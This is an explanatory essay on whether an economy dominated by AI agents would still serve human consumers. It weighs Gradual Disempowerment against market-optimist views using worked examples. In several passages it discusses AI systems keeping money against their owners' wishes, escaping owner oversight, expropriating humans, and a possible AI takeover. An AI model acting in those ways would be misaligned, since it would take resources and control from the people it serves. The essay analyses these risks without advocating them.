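# Would AI agents serve human consumers if humans were a minority in the economy?

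## What it means for humans to be a minority of economic actors

An AI agent is software that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with little supervision. The plan can include buying, selling and signing contracts. Economists have begun to ask what would happen if AI agents did most of the producing, trading and spending in an economy. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a talk to economists, Korinek (2018) asked what would make an economy serve machines as well as people, and whether a working economy needs people at all.

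*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the modern economy as mainly a system of humans producing for other humans. Growers, roasters and baristas, for example, make coffee for people who pay for it, and most of those people earned the money by making something for somebody else. If AI agents took over much of that activity, humans would be a minority in it, and firms might or might not go on making what humans want. That depends a good deal on what "minority" means, because AI agents could outnumber humans while humans still held all the money.

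### Four senses of "minority"

The number of actors is a nearly useless measure of whether humans are a minority in the economy, partly because AI agents are hard to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection. When the user accepts, the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, the copies bring in agents from other companies, and some of those agents vanish once the job is over. The assistant and its copies could be counted as eighteen agents or as one. Arbel and colleagues need a count because they want courts to know whom to punish when something goes wrong. But a coffee roaster selling to these agents doesn't need one, because it cares about how much money is behind an order, and copying an agent adds no money.

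Counting transactions is easier but not much more informative. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees. Its Claude models asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell, received a $100 budget for each, and then haggled with one another without human intervention. The models struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, but people owned the budgets and the goods, and they met afterwards to exchange the goods.

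That leaves two measures based on money. The spending share is human spending as a fraction of all spending in the economy. The human ownership share is the fraction of the economy's wealth that humans own. The two tend to move together because wealth yields income, which pays for purchases, but they can diverge. People who live on public transfers may spend a lot while owning little. People may also legally own every company while the companies reinvest all their revenue in computers and pay their owners nothing.

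### Delegated agents and own-account agents

A delegated agent buys or sells on the instructions of a person or firm, using that person's or firm's money. An own-account agent controls resources and spends them on its own ends or upkeep, with no human beneficiary directing it. The human share of spending depends almost entirely on how much money each kind handles.

In a country of 100 million people who each spend $50,000 a year, total spending is $5 trillion. If each person has ten delegated agents to do the shopping, people are only one actor in eleven and carry out no transactions themselves, but the human share of spending is still 100 per cent. If the country instead has no delegated agents but a hundred own-account agents with budgets of $50 billion each, only about one actor in a million is a machine. The machines also spend $5 trillion, however, so the human share falls to half.

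| | Humans among all actors | Human spending | Human spending share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion delegated agents | 9% | $5 trillion | 100% |
| A hundred own-account agents | over 99.99% | $5 trillion | 50% |

The law barely recognizes own-account agents. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with laws or bills of this general kind. The Ohio Legislature's *H.B. 469* would go further by barring an AI system from owning or controlling property and attributing any such assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Under such a rule, every own-account agent would formally be managing someone else's property.

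Even proposals that favour AI-run businesses include an owner. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe a company that an AI agent manages day to day. The company could hold property and take on debts, but it would have a single member, "a person or an entity", who must keep it adequately capitalised. If that member is itself a company, the human owners are further up the chain of ownership. Arbel and colleagues propose something similar but would require the owners to be identifiable humans.

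Legal ownership does not guarantee control, though. If the member of such a company never withdraws money or reads its logs, the agent in charge spends as it sees fit, and the member is the owner in name only. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs that run their proposed corporation to guard its assets for the sake of their own goals, because an AI cannot run without computing power. Kulveit and colleagues allow that some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. Registers could therefore show 100 per cent human ownership even if humans no longer directed a good part of the spending.

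The need to keep running may be enough to motivate AI agents to take part in an economy. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) placed simulated agents in environments where resources were limited and continued operation took energy. Without any economic instructions, the agents produced things, exchanged resources and negotiated over access to opportunities. Because the scarcity was built into the simulation, the result is evidence of what agents do under such pressure, not of how many real agents face it. The closest example in Project Deal came when an employee told her agent that it could buy a single item under $5 as a gift to itself, and it paid $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls. Even that is a borderline case, since the money and the idea were hers.

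How an own-account agent spends its income matters as much as how much it has. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a toy economy with two humans and one AI agent, in which the AI agent sells the more rewarding service but buys only from itself. A human who pays it receives a reward of 100 but never gets any of the money back. In the equilibrium that the paper works out, the two humans therefore keep buying from each other and pass up the better service. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the AI agent buys nothing from people. An own-account agent that rented land or bought electricity from human owners would return money to them, which they could spend on whatever they liked.

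### How profit picks the buyer

Firms do not set out to serve humans or machines. They compare expected profits, which for a single product come to roughly this:

expected profit = units sold × (price − cost per unit) − fixed cost

The fixed cost is whatever the firm must pay to offer the product at all, however many units it sells.

Suppose a firm has a building with a good power connection. It could roast coffee there and sell 200,000 bags a year at $10 each. With costs of $8 a bag and a fixed cost of $100,000, it would make $300,000. It could instead house servers for an own-account agent and make $400,000, so it houses the servers. If coffee drinkers were willing to pay $11 a bag for the same quantity, the roastery would make $500,000 and the firm would roast coffee instead. The firm doesn't have to know whether its customers are people. It also doesn't consider how much they need the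 coffee, since someone who longs for coffee but has only $2 adds nothing to expected sales.

Consumers who are outbid do not necessarily go without. The coffee drinkers lost one building, but another firm can still open a roastery wherever $300,000 is more than the site and the money would earn in some other use. How many such places remain depends on which resources are scarce, and much of the disagreement about a human minority is over that question.

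Prices also carry information. Firms learn something about what people want when people will pay more for one thing than for another. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that when AI agents shop for people, this holds only if the agents' errors are not all biased in the same direction.

### From the coffee bean to the chip

Some buyers want a product only to make or sell something else. For example, a grower might sell the beans for one cup of coffee to a roaster for $0.50, the roaster might sell them to a café for $1.50, and the café might sell the cup for $5. Sales total $7, but the economy has produced only $5 worth of coffee, because the price of the cup already includes the beans. Krugman and Wells make the same point in their economics textbook with iron ore, steel and a car, where sales total $34,700 but the finished car is worth $21,500.

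Sales of beans are intermediate purchases, meaning that the buyer uses up the beans in making something else to sell. These sales depend on the last sale in the chain. If people stop buying cups of coffee, the café stops ordering beans and, a little later, the roaster does too. Two firms' agents could trade the same sack of beans a thousand times without producing any more coffee, which is another reason to distrust a count of transactions.

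The café does not use up its espresso machine in a single cup, so statisticians treat the purchase as investment. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in BEA (2019), counts a business's purchase of a fixed asset as investment and a household's purchase of a durable good, such as a car, as consumption. Both belong to final demand, the purchases that firms do not use up in making something else for sale. van de Ven (2022), in a course on national accounts, sets out the same division between intermediate and final use. The word "final" is slightly misleading, because a purchase can count as final before a person has received anything.

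Investment statistics don't show whether a purchase will end up serving human consumers. This seldom matters for an espresso machine, because it's easy to see who drinks the coffee, but it matters a lot for chips. Suppose an AI firm buys $1 million of chips, which the accounts record as $1 million of investment. The chips might run a service that plans café deliveries and makes coffee a little cheaper. They might instead run an own-account agent that designs better chips, sells the designs to a chipmaker and spends the income on more chips, a loop in which no human consumes anything. Or human shareholders might own the loop and spend their dividends on coffee, in which case the chips serve people through ownership. All three cases look identical in the statistics on the day of the purchase, and the firm itself may not know which one will occur.

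Korinek traces part of the difficulty to a habit of classification. Standard economics treats humans as agents who absorb consumption spending and machines as objects that absorb investment spending. The alternative he proposes is symmetric: humans and machines are both entities that absorb output to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. Write *N* for the number of entities of each type and *x* for the output that each one absorbs. Total output *Y* then divides without remainder:

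*x*(human) × *N*(human) + *x*(machine) × *N*(machine) = *Y*

This shows why a headcount misleads, since *N* matters only when multiplied by *x*. The machine term differs from own-account spending because it includes the espresso machine and the delivery-planning chips as well as the chips that only make more chips. A firm's purchases count as human spending as long as people direct the firm and stand to receive its earnings. A count of consumption alone is narrower and easier to measure, and it gives a lower human share.

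### More spending, smaller share

Absolute spending is how much humans spend in total, adjusted for prices. It can rise while their spending share falls. Most of the debate about humans becoming a minority in the economy is over which of the two determines whether people get what they want.

Suppose humans spend $90 trillion a year in an economy where total spending is $100 trillion. Some decades later, they spend $180 trillion a year and the total has reached $1,800 trillion. People can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 90 per cent to 10 per cent.

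Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment. People keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but lose influence over the economy's direction, and general prosperity may hide the change. Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Relative disempowerment does not automatically lead to absolute disempowerment. For that to happen in the example, human spending would have to fall, or the prices of what people buy would have to rise faster than their incomes.

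The $180 trillion has to be adjusted using the prices of what people buy, such as food, housing, medicine and coffee. Korinek assumes that what humans absorb takes more human labour to make than what machines absorb, so the price of the machines' basket falls faster. An average over both baskets would make people look better off than they are, because it would include the rapidly falling prices of things they never buy.

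### What would count as being served

One sign of whether an economy still serves its human consumers is availability, meaning whether people can buy a product where they live. Another is price relative to income. A product whose price rises from $5 to $10 has become more affordable for someone whose income has tripled.

When agents shop for consumers, the agent's quality affects what consumers get, but quality is harder to observe because people are not always good judges of it. In parallel runs of Project Deal, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model as their agent without telling them. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. This was a small pilot among volunteers at one company,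 but it is a reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys alone.

Humans could also lose influence over what gets developed. A person might have cheap, excellent coffee but no treatment for a disease, because the laboratories that could have worked on the disease found it more profitable to work on cooling chips. No price index would register this loss, since the missing drug never had a price. The closest available evidence is probably where research money goes and whose expected purchases justify it. Kulveit and colleagues regard the loss of this influence as enormous even if living standards never fall below today's. Even if it is smaller than they believe, it is a separate loss from a fall in living standards.

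## The view that markets serve anyone who can pay

The optimistic answer is that people get what they can pay for, whoever else is in the market. On this view, only the absolute amount they spend matters, so a fall in their share of total spending does them no harm.

### Why richer buyers need not crowd people out

Shoes are a useful example because people need them and servers don't. Suppose a pair costs $30 to make and people will pay $50 for it. A firm gains $20 by making and selling the pair, so the sale is worth making.

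Suppose that own-account agents have far more money than people do and spend all of it on chips. The chipmakers may earn a fortune, but that doesn't turn the shoemaker's $20 gain into a loss. Similarly, a baker will still sell bread even if the jeweller next door takes in a hundred times as much.

If existing shoemakers switched to making chips, shoes would become scarce, the price would rise to perhaps $60, and each pair would bring a gain of $30. Economists call it free entry when nothing stops a new firm from setting up to earn that gain. As more firms enter, their competition pushes the price back down towards $30. An economy full of AI agents should have plenty of potential entrants, because a new shoe company could staff itself with copies of existing software.

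The human share of spending isn't a factor in this argument, but own-account agents can still raise a shoemaker's costs by outbidding the shoemaker for floor space and electricity, just as one outbid the coffee drinkers for a building. If that raises the cost of a pair to $55, anyone who can pay only $50 goes without. So other buyers' wealth is harmless only as long as they don't want the same inputs. The argument also assumes that enough people want a given shoe to cover the fixed cost of designing it.

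The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to machines in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argued that people choosing a country to retire to look for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and don't consult surveys of what the locals value. He compared robots far more capable than people to those locals. If the robots got what they wanted mainly through voluntary trade, he wrote, people "shouldn’t much care what exactly they want".

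Hanson allowed for two exceptions. Newcomers make hikers worse off by crowding the trails, and they make natives who share their taste in food better off because local shops then stock more of it. He thought that peace and productivity usually matter more than either effect. But he was reasoning from immigrants, who eat the same kinds of things as everyone else. Own-account agents would need no food but a lot of electricity, so both exceptions could be larger in their case.

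The gains from trade are also limited. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if that economy were devoted above all to pleasing them. Hanson's argument gives people reason to expect only the gains from trade, though these could still be very large.

### Rich humans and subsistence robots

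The robots Hanson has in mind are mostly "ems", emulations of human brains running on computers. Ems are software, so anyone who wants another worker can copy one. In *Roberts On Robots*, Hanson compares cheap robots to trillions of immigrants waiting offshore who would work for a dollar an hour. If a country admitted as many as wanted to come, wages would fall to a dollar an hour. Wages for ems could fall until they only covered the cost of running an em. Another of his posts, *Future Fertility*, gives a more general reason to expect low incomes in the long run. If a population can double faster than the economy does, income per head must fall until it reaches subsistence.

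In 2011 Hanson discussed the scenario with Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, and they almost completely agreed. Hanson wrote that they had concluded the tiny fraction of future humans who are not robots might well keep a high average standard of living, while most of our descendants would live near subsistence. Caplan found this wording eccentric and restated the conclusion in *What the Future Holds*, on the Econlib blog. In his version, humans continue to consume well above subsistence, while the intelligent machines that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to subsist. Wages fall to subsistence for both, but humans also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

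Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer, and Thomas Malthus argued that populations grow until most people are poor. Hanson and Caplan describe the same world, and both expect biological humans to be comfortable in it, but Hanson, unlike Caplan, counts the ems as human.

That comfort comes from owning things. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan’s Case For Socialism* amended the slogan to plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. A person who owned nothing would have to live on a robot's wage, and would need food and somewhere to sleep rather than the electricity and cooling an em needs. One of Caplan's readers on Econlib (2011) pointed out that this wage would probably be too little to keep a human alive.

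The two returned to the subject when Hanson published *The Age of Em* in 2016. Hanson hoped that ordinary people would become the retirees of the new world. They originally owned everything from which the em economy grew, so as a group they could keep substantial wealth in real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. He still called them marginalized, a word Caplan objected to in a review on Econlib that year. Caplan wrote that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalized, however outnumbered they were. He argued that humans in the age of em would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge".

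Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had used the word to acknowledge a common complaint from his audiences, who disliked the idea that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action. He agreed that humans could "for a while" own most of the em world and direct how its spare resources are spent. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan asked whether it makes sense to feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't personally assemble cars.

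The comparison with shareholders works because these humans, though a minority of the population, own a large majority of the economy. They could still account for a small share of spending. When one of Caplan's readers asked what ems would produce and why, Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means things such as computers, energy, cooling and communication. So most output in his scenario would already go to machines, while people lived well on the returns from their property. Neither economist tested the harder case, in which humans own only 5 per cent of the economy and still live well. Hanson's qualifier "for a while" allows for the possibility that human ownership later falls that low.

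Caplan pressed Hanson on whether humans would keep their property. Ems run so fast that they experience thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be about 40 per cent, which implies roughly a hundred em generations a year. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees. Caplan doesn't think the danger is real, because he expects people to select ems for docility. He made the calculation to argue against Hanson's version of the future, in which ems have much the same motives as people.

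### A small fraction of an enormous output

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) also begins with human owners. If machines did almost all the work, wages would disappear, but as long as humans still owned the capital, "the total income received by the human population would grow astronomically". He adds that a small fraction of the owners' wealth, passed on through charity or taxation, could make people who own nothing rich too.

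If output grows by a factor *G* and people receive a share *s* of it, their income is *s* × *G* times the original output. A world that produces $100 trillion a year for 8 billion people produces $12,500 per person. If output grows a thousandfold and the human share falls to 1 per cent, people receive $125,000 each on average. The share would have to fall to 0.1 per cent to bring the average back to $12,500.

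The outcome then depends on *G*. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, take as a premise that superintelligent machines would raise growth rates, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with a researcher who takes such growth seriously, describes economies growing a thousandfold and each person affording the equivalent of hundreds of machine helpers. It also describes a point beyond which growth would have to happen off Earth, because the economy would use so much power that it heated the planet faster than the planet could radiate the heat away.

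Enormous output also doesn't help much if the things people need become expensive. In *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant imagined a world of trillionaires in which a cup of clean water costs a million. If every new human or AI could draw on a common pool of money, the population would probably grow until resources ran short, and software can multiply very quickly. One solution in the group's summary of Bostrom is to make parents provide for their offspring from their own funds.

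Somebody also has to hand over the small fraction, and a billionaire could refuse to give up a thousandth of their income even if they wouldn't miss it. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let the poor live very well. But he expects less redistribution than today, because rich countries have had to share wealth and power with the skilled workers they depend on, and cheap AI labour would remove much of that pressure.

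### McAllester's fully automated economy

Money is of little use to people if production doesn't respond to it. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) studies an economy in which humans don't make or manage anything, and sets out conditions under which it would produce what people want.

The model has three ingredients. Commodities are the things that the economy makes, uses up or sells, such as electricity and bread. Processes turn some commodities into others in fixed proportions, and each can run quickly, slowly or not at all. Endowments are supplies that nature provides, such as land. The amount of commodity *i* left over for people is

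*x*(*i*) = endowment(*i*) + sum over all processes *k* of *z*(*k*) × [output(*k*, *i*) − input(*k*, *i*)]

Here *z*(*k*) is the rate at which process *k* runs, and the brackets contain the amount of the commodity the process makes, minus the amount it uses up, when it runs at a rate of one. No *x*(*i*) can be negative, because the economy can't use up more of anything than it has.

McAllester then defines the purpose of the economy as maximizing the value of human consumption, which is the sum of *p*(*i*) × *x*(*i*) over all commodities on sale to people. Here *p*(*i*) is the price at which people buy exactly the amount on offer, *x*(*i*). He likens purchases to votes on what the economy should make, but concedes that rich people get more votes than poor people.

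Some commodities, such as car engines, may only ever be bought as inputs to production. McAllester calls these internal commodities and sets their consumer price at zero. Firms still need to value them, so the model gives each one a shadow price, which is roughly the value, at current prices, of the extra human consumption that one more unit would make possible.

The main result goes back to Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who in 1939 developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints. Here, "optimal" means that no small, feasible change to the plan would raise the value of human consumption at current prices. A plan is optimal if and only if there are shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

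For example, suppose two processes share 1,000 units of electricity a day. Roasting turns 2 units into a bag of coffee, and baking turns 1 unit into a loaf of bread. People spend $2,400 a day on coffee and $1,600 on bread, whatever the prices.

| | First plan | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 400 bags at $6 | 300 bags at $8 |
| Bread | 200 loaves at $8 | 400 loaves at $4 |
| Roasting revenue per unit of electricity | $3 | $4 |
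| Baking revenue per unit of electricity | $8 | $4 |

Under the first plan, no electricity price lets both the roaster and the baker break even. At $3 a unit, the roaster breaks even and the baker makes $5 a loaf. At $8, the baker breaks even and the roaster loses $10 a bag. The plan is also wasteful for consumers, because moving 2 units of electricity from roasting to baking would replace one bag worth $6 with two loaves worth $16.

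As electricity moves to baking, bread gets cheaper and coffee gets more expensive. Under the optimal plan, the same move would swap $8 of coffee for $8 of bread, so it gains nothing. The shadow price of electricity is $4 per unit, and both processes break even. An old roasting machine that needs 3 units of electricity per bag would use $12 of it to make $8 of coffee, so it stays idle.

Prices like these guarantee an optimum because a small change in the plan changes the total value by each process's profit multiplied by the change in its rate. Active processes make no profit, so speeding them up or slowing them down adds nothing. Idle processes can only be switched on, and none of them would make a profit. This condition on idle processes also expresses free entry mathematically, because it means that no newcomer could make a profit. A central planner who cares only about what people buy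 and competing firms that care only about profit can therefore arrive at the same plan.

But McAllester assumes that only human purchases count. Suppose an own-account agent arrives with $4,000 a day to spend on electricity for its servers, while people's budgets stay the same. The price of electricity doubles to $8. The agent takes 500 units, and people get 150 bags of coffee and 200 loaves of bread, half of what they had. If the agent's purchases count like anyone else's, every active process still breaks even and the old roasting machine is still unprofitable. McAllester's objective would give the agent's electricity back to the roaster and the baker, but an ordinary market would not. McAllester shows how an automated economy could serve people and writes that it should, but he gives no reason to expect that it will.

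Even when only people count, a plan can pass the model's test while leaving out something people would have loved, because a product that nobody currently sells to consumers has a price of zero in the model. McAllester acknowledges this. Processes in the model can also run at any rate, however low, without a fixed cost, so we can't use it to predict whether products for small groups would survive.

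The model also doesn't specify where people get their money. In the optimal plan, people spend $4,000 a day, and the 1,000 units of electricity, at $4 each, are also worth $4,000. The two figures match because the processes used only break even, so everything people spend goes to whoever owns the electricity. People get their money back if they own it, but if own-account agents own it, people need a new $4,000 from somewhere every day. McAllester remarks that prices would reflect human values better if everyone received the same universal basic income, but his model leaves out who would pay for it.

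### What the view depends on

The first condition is secure property, because a seller who can take a customer's money has no reason to provide anything in return. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AIs would each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, although the conflict would harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that a long series of small trades becomes worth more than an attack. They don't regard this as a complete solution. It would also make it legal for AI agents to trade on their own account, and those agents might outspend the human customers the law was meant to protect.

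People also need income other than wages. Hanson and Caplan expect it to come from property, and *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes wide international shareholding in the companies that develop advanced AI, which would spread that property further. But owning property at the start may not be enough. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares human owners to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution.

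The argument works best for reproducible goods, whose supply can expand at roughly constant or falling cost. If own-account agents want more software, somebody can make more without taking any away from people. The argument is much weaker for irreproducible factors, which are inputs in fixed supply, such as land. Another of Caplan's readers on Econlib objected in 2011 that rents would become exorbitant in a world crowded with robots, and that people would still need somewhere to live even if they could make food without farmland.

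Finally, new firms have to be able to enter the market. If one company controlled the only AI systems that could run a shoe factory, it would probably still sell people shoes, because it would gain from each sale. But without competitors, it could charge close to the most people would pay, so much of any rise in their incomes could go to the company.

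## The view that a shrinking share of spending leaves humans unserved

Kulveit and colleagues examine where people's money comes from, whereas the optimists mostly assume that people have it. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work, and the researchers argue that economies have served people fairly well because production needed them as workers and as customers. If AI systems take over the work, people lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what firms make.

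### Why being needed matters

Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output in the United States, and that pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People sometimes steer this economy on purpose, for example by striking or boycotting a company, but far more often they steer it unintentionally through the jobs they choose and the things they buy. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended steering matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

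Earlier machines took over some tasks but left others to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI could do all of that. Firms that insisted on human supervision would then lose business to firms that didn't, and investors would stop paying to train people for a job as soon as they expected it to be automated, possibly years beforehand.

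David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He said there might always be some wage at which a person's work was worth having, but employing people might not be worth the trouble. Firms wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, he said, and adults could end up in the same position.

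This explains why people might lose their wages. It doesn't yet show that they would go without, because they could have other income.

### Rich without influence, or short of necessities

In relative disempowerment, the milder of the paper's two outcomes, people still have income from investments, public transfers or a basic income, but they lose influence over what the economy produces. Almost all economic activity might eventually consist of building computers and running "human-incomprehensible calculations directed toward human-irrelevant goals".

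Kulveit and colleagues find a parallel in Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, though some things could still be plentiful. If thinking is cheap, people might have endless virtual worlds and mood-lifting drugs but be unable to afford a home.

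The paper describes three ways humans could end up unserved. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that human survival depends on. Or economic decisions might become too fast and complex for people to take part in. A smaller human share of spending isn't enough to cause any of these by itself, though it comes closest to being enough in the case of land.

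In the earlier example, human spending doubles from $90 trillion to $180 trillion while total spending rises from $100 trillion to $1,800 trillion. Suppose everyone, human or machine, spends a tenth of their money on land, and the amount of land is fixed. People's share of the land falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, even though they spend twice as much on it, because the price has risen eighteenfold. So for something in fixed supply, the share of spending can matter more than the amount. This assumes that machines want land as much as people do. If they wanted none, people would have all of it. It also matters who owns the land, since human landlords would collect the higher rents.

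A factory that makes baby formula, like the shoemaker earlier, can go on covering its costs, including its fixed costs, however rich other buyers become. It would close only if people's absolute spending fell or its costs rose. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that as the human share of spending falls, markets might drop resource-intensive human goods for more profitable AI-focused activities. For that to happen, one of those two changes would have to accompany the falling share.

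The cost of capital might well rise. Beren expects rapid growth to make capital scarce and returns on it high. If investors can earn 30 per cent a year from data centres, they won't put $100,000 into a bakery's oven unless it earns $30,000 a year, where $8,000 might have been enough before. Bread would become more expensive even if data centres used no flour. People with savings would earn the higher return too, so the main losers would be people with nothing invested.

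The argument from speed and complexity has little to do with the human share of spending. People could own 90 per cent of an economy and still be unable to follow it, just as many savers today don't know what their pension fund holds. They need a delegated agent that understands the markets and acts in their interest. Duvenaud thinks such agents are the biggest reason for hope, but he worries that governments and companies would give the public only restricted versions. The paper compares people who have lost their say in this way to cattle on an industrial farm. Farm cattle are fed, so the comparison illustrates a loss of control better than it illustrates hunger.

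### When more for machines means less for people

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people will get less because markets increasingly work for AI systems. The total effort in a market can grow, so people can get more even as their share shrinks. Suppose an economy has 100 research laboratories, 90 of which work on human problems. If it later has 1,800 laboratories, 180 of which work on human problems, people have twice as many laboratories working for them, even though the share has fallen from 90% to 10%. The inference holds only if the supply of something both kinds of laboratory need, such as electricity, can't grow with them.

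The paper makes a similar jump when it says that a falling labour share reduces what households can buy. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that this is true only if the labour share falls faster than purchasing power grows. If the labour share dropped from 60 to 6 per cent while output grew twentyfold, total pay would double. The reader still accepted the broader argument, because a shrinking fraction of all spending would follow human preferences. That supports a claim of relative disempowerment, but it doesn't show that anyone would go hungry.

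Two other commenters disagreed about how much people would need. One wrote that feeding everyone costs around 1 per cent of world output today, and would cost a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The other called food "a pretty low bar" and said keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take about 100 per cent of today's output. Both can be right, in which case people's share of output could fall much further before they went hungry than before they became poorer.

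### What happened to the aristocracy

European aristocrats are one historical test of whether a group can lose its share of the economy and still live well. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the capital, mainly land, and controlled politics. They looked well placed to profit from factories and railways, which needed large investments. Beren argues that they lost their position because the new wealth came from new kinds of capital, mostly built up by newcomers. Duvenaud makes the same comparison in an interview passage posted by Wilbin, saying that the English aristocracy could see what was happening and still mostly missed out.

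Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, was more optimistic in his reply to Kulveit and colleagues' paper on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 January 2025. He argued that because the economy isn't zero-sum, individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off when their class lost influence, and most other people gained. Similarly, humans and AI systems could both gain from trade even if their goals were quite different. He added that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, in which case a smaller role for humans could be a good thing.

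Another forum member, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to offer in such a trade. Barnett answered that they would have property. He said retirees already live comfortably on savings, investments and government support without working, and that the law protects them even though the rest of society could easily overpower them. Turner doubted that human laws would bind a superintelligence, and asked whether chimpanzees could have passed a law to keep humans out of their forests.

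It isn't clear how well the aristocrats did. On LessWrong, one of Beren's readers said that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that kept their titles and money. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, and many lost their position through revolution or land reform. Another reader asked for a chart of what typically became of them, but nobody had one. Beren thinks many descendants are probably no worse off than they would have been without industrialization. He would rather be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago.

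Even if Barnett is right about the aristocrats, the other consumers in their economy shared their physical needs, and people in an AI economy might not have that advantage. Kulveit and colleagues stress that past societies, however badly they treated people, still depended on them and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Aristocrats who had lost all influence could still buy modern medicine and central heating, which millions of other people had helped to pay for through their spending and taxes. Own-account agents would have no use for either. People would still benefit from anything that both they and the agents wanted, such as cheaper electricity, but they might have to pay for new medicines largely by themselves.

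The paper also treats the loss of influence as a harm in itself, regardless of living standards, and the aristocrats certainly lost theirs. Barnett doesn't deny this, but he thinks what others gain can make up for it. This part of the disagreement is about values, so better data on the aristocracy wouldn't settle it.

### Who would hold the money

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, made the most detailed criticism of the economic argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. He sees two ways for the human share to fall. AI systems could own property and keep what they earn, or they could spend money on people's behalf without doing what those people want.

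Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated. This matters because humans' share of spending doesn't show how that spending is divided among them. If a thousand people owned everything, humans could do all the spending while billions of people went without.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the paper relies on an unstated premise. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that more and more AI systems will act without a human owner in control, because owners who keep stepping in will lose to owners who don't. That is a good reason to expect unsupervised agents, but such agents can still hand their profits to their owners. As Davidson points out, a person could compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it. The AI would become an own-account agent only if somebody let it keep the money or it started keeping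 the money against its owner's wishes.

Davidson adds that even AI systems that earned wages might have little effect on demand, because they might earn only enough to keep running, like Hanson's ems, and have nothing left to spend as they pleased. One commenter replied that by this logic monkeys had nothing to fear from humans, as long as humans kept multiplying until they were poor. Davidson answered that no part of the human economy serves monkeys, whereas part of an AI economy would still serve people. That is a fair distinction, but the commenter has a point about resources, because a billion agents with no savings could still make electricity very expensive if they spent their whole income on it.

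Kulveit replied that people may not control income collected in their names. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs for the Crown since about the thirteenth century. The king once had much say over that money and now has almost none. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown. On this reading, the history of the monarchy is closer to a violent AI takeover than to the slow drift the paper describes.

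Public transfers could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then rely on a state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and needed them much less. Today, someone who loses their savings can usually go back to work, though Barnett's retirees often can't. In a fully automated economy, no one would have that option.

The authors have also discussed how AI systems might come to hold money. On LessWrong, a critic listed three features of today's world that make complete disempowerment less likely. One of the authors replied that the one concerning AI rights was the most important and would probably be the first to break down. In a later essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit, like Korinek, objects to the assumption that only humans consume. He argues that if AI systems own capital and spend it on their own goals, that spending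 should probably count as consumption too. He asks economists who model the future to say whether the AIs in their models own capital.

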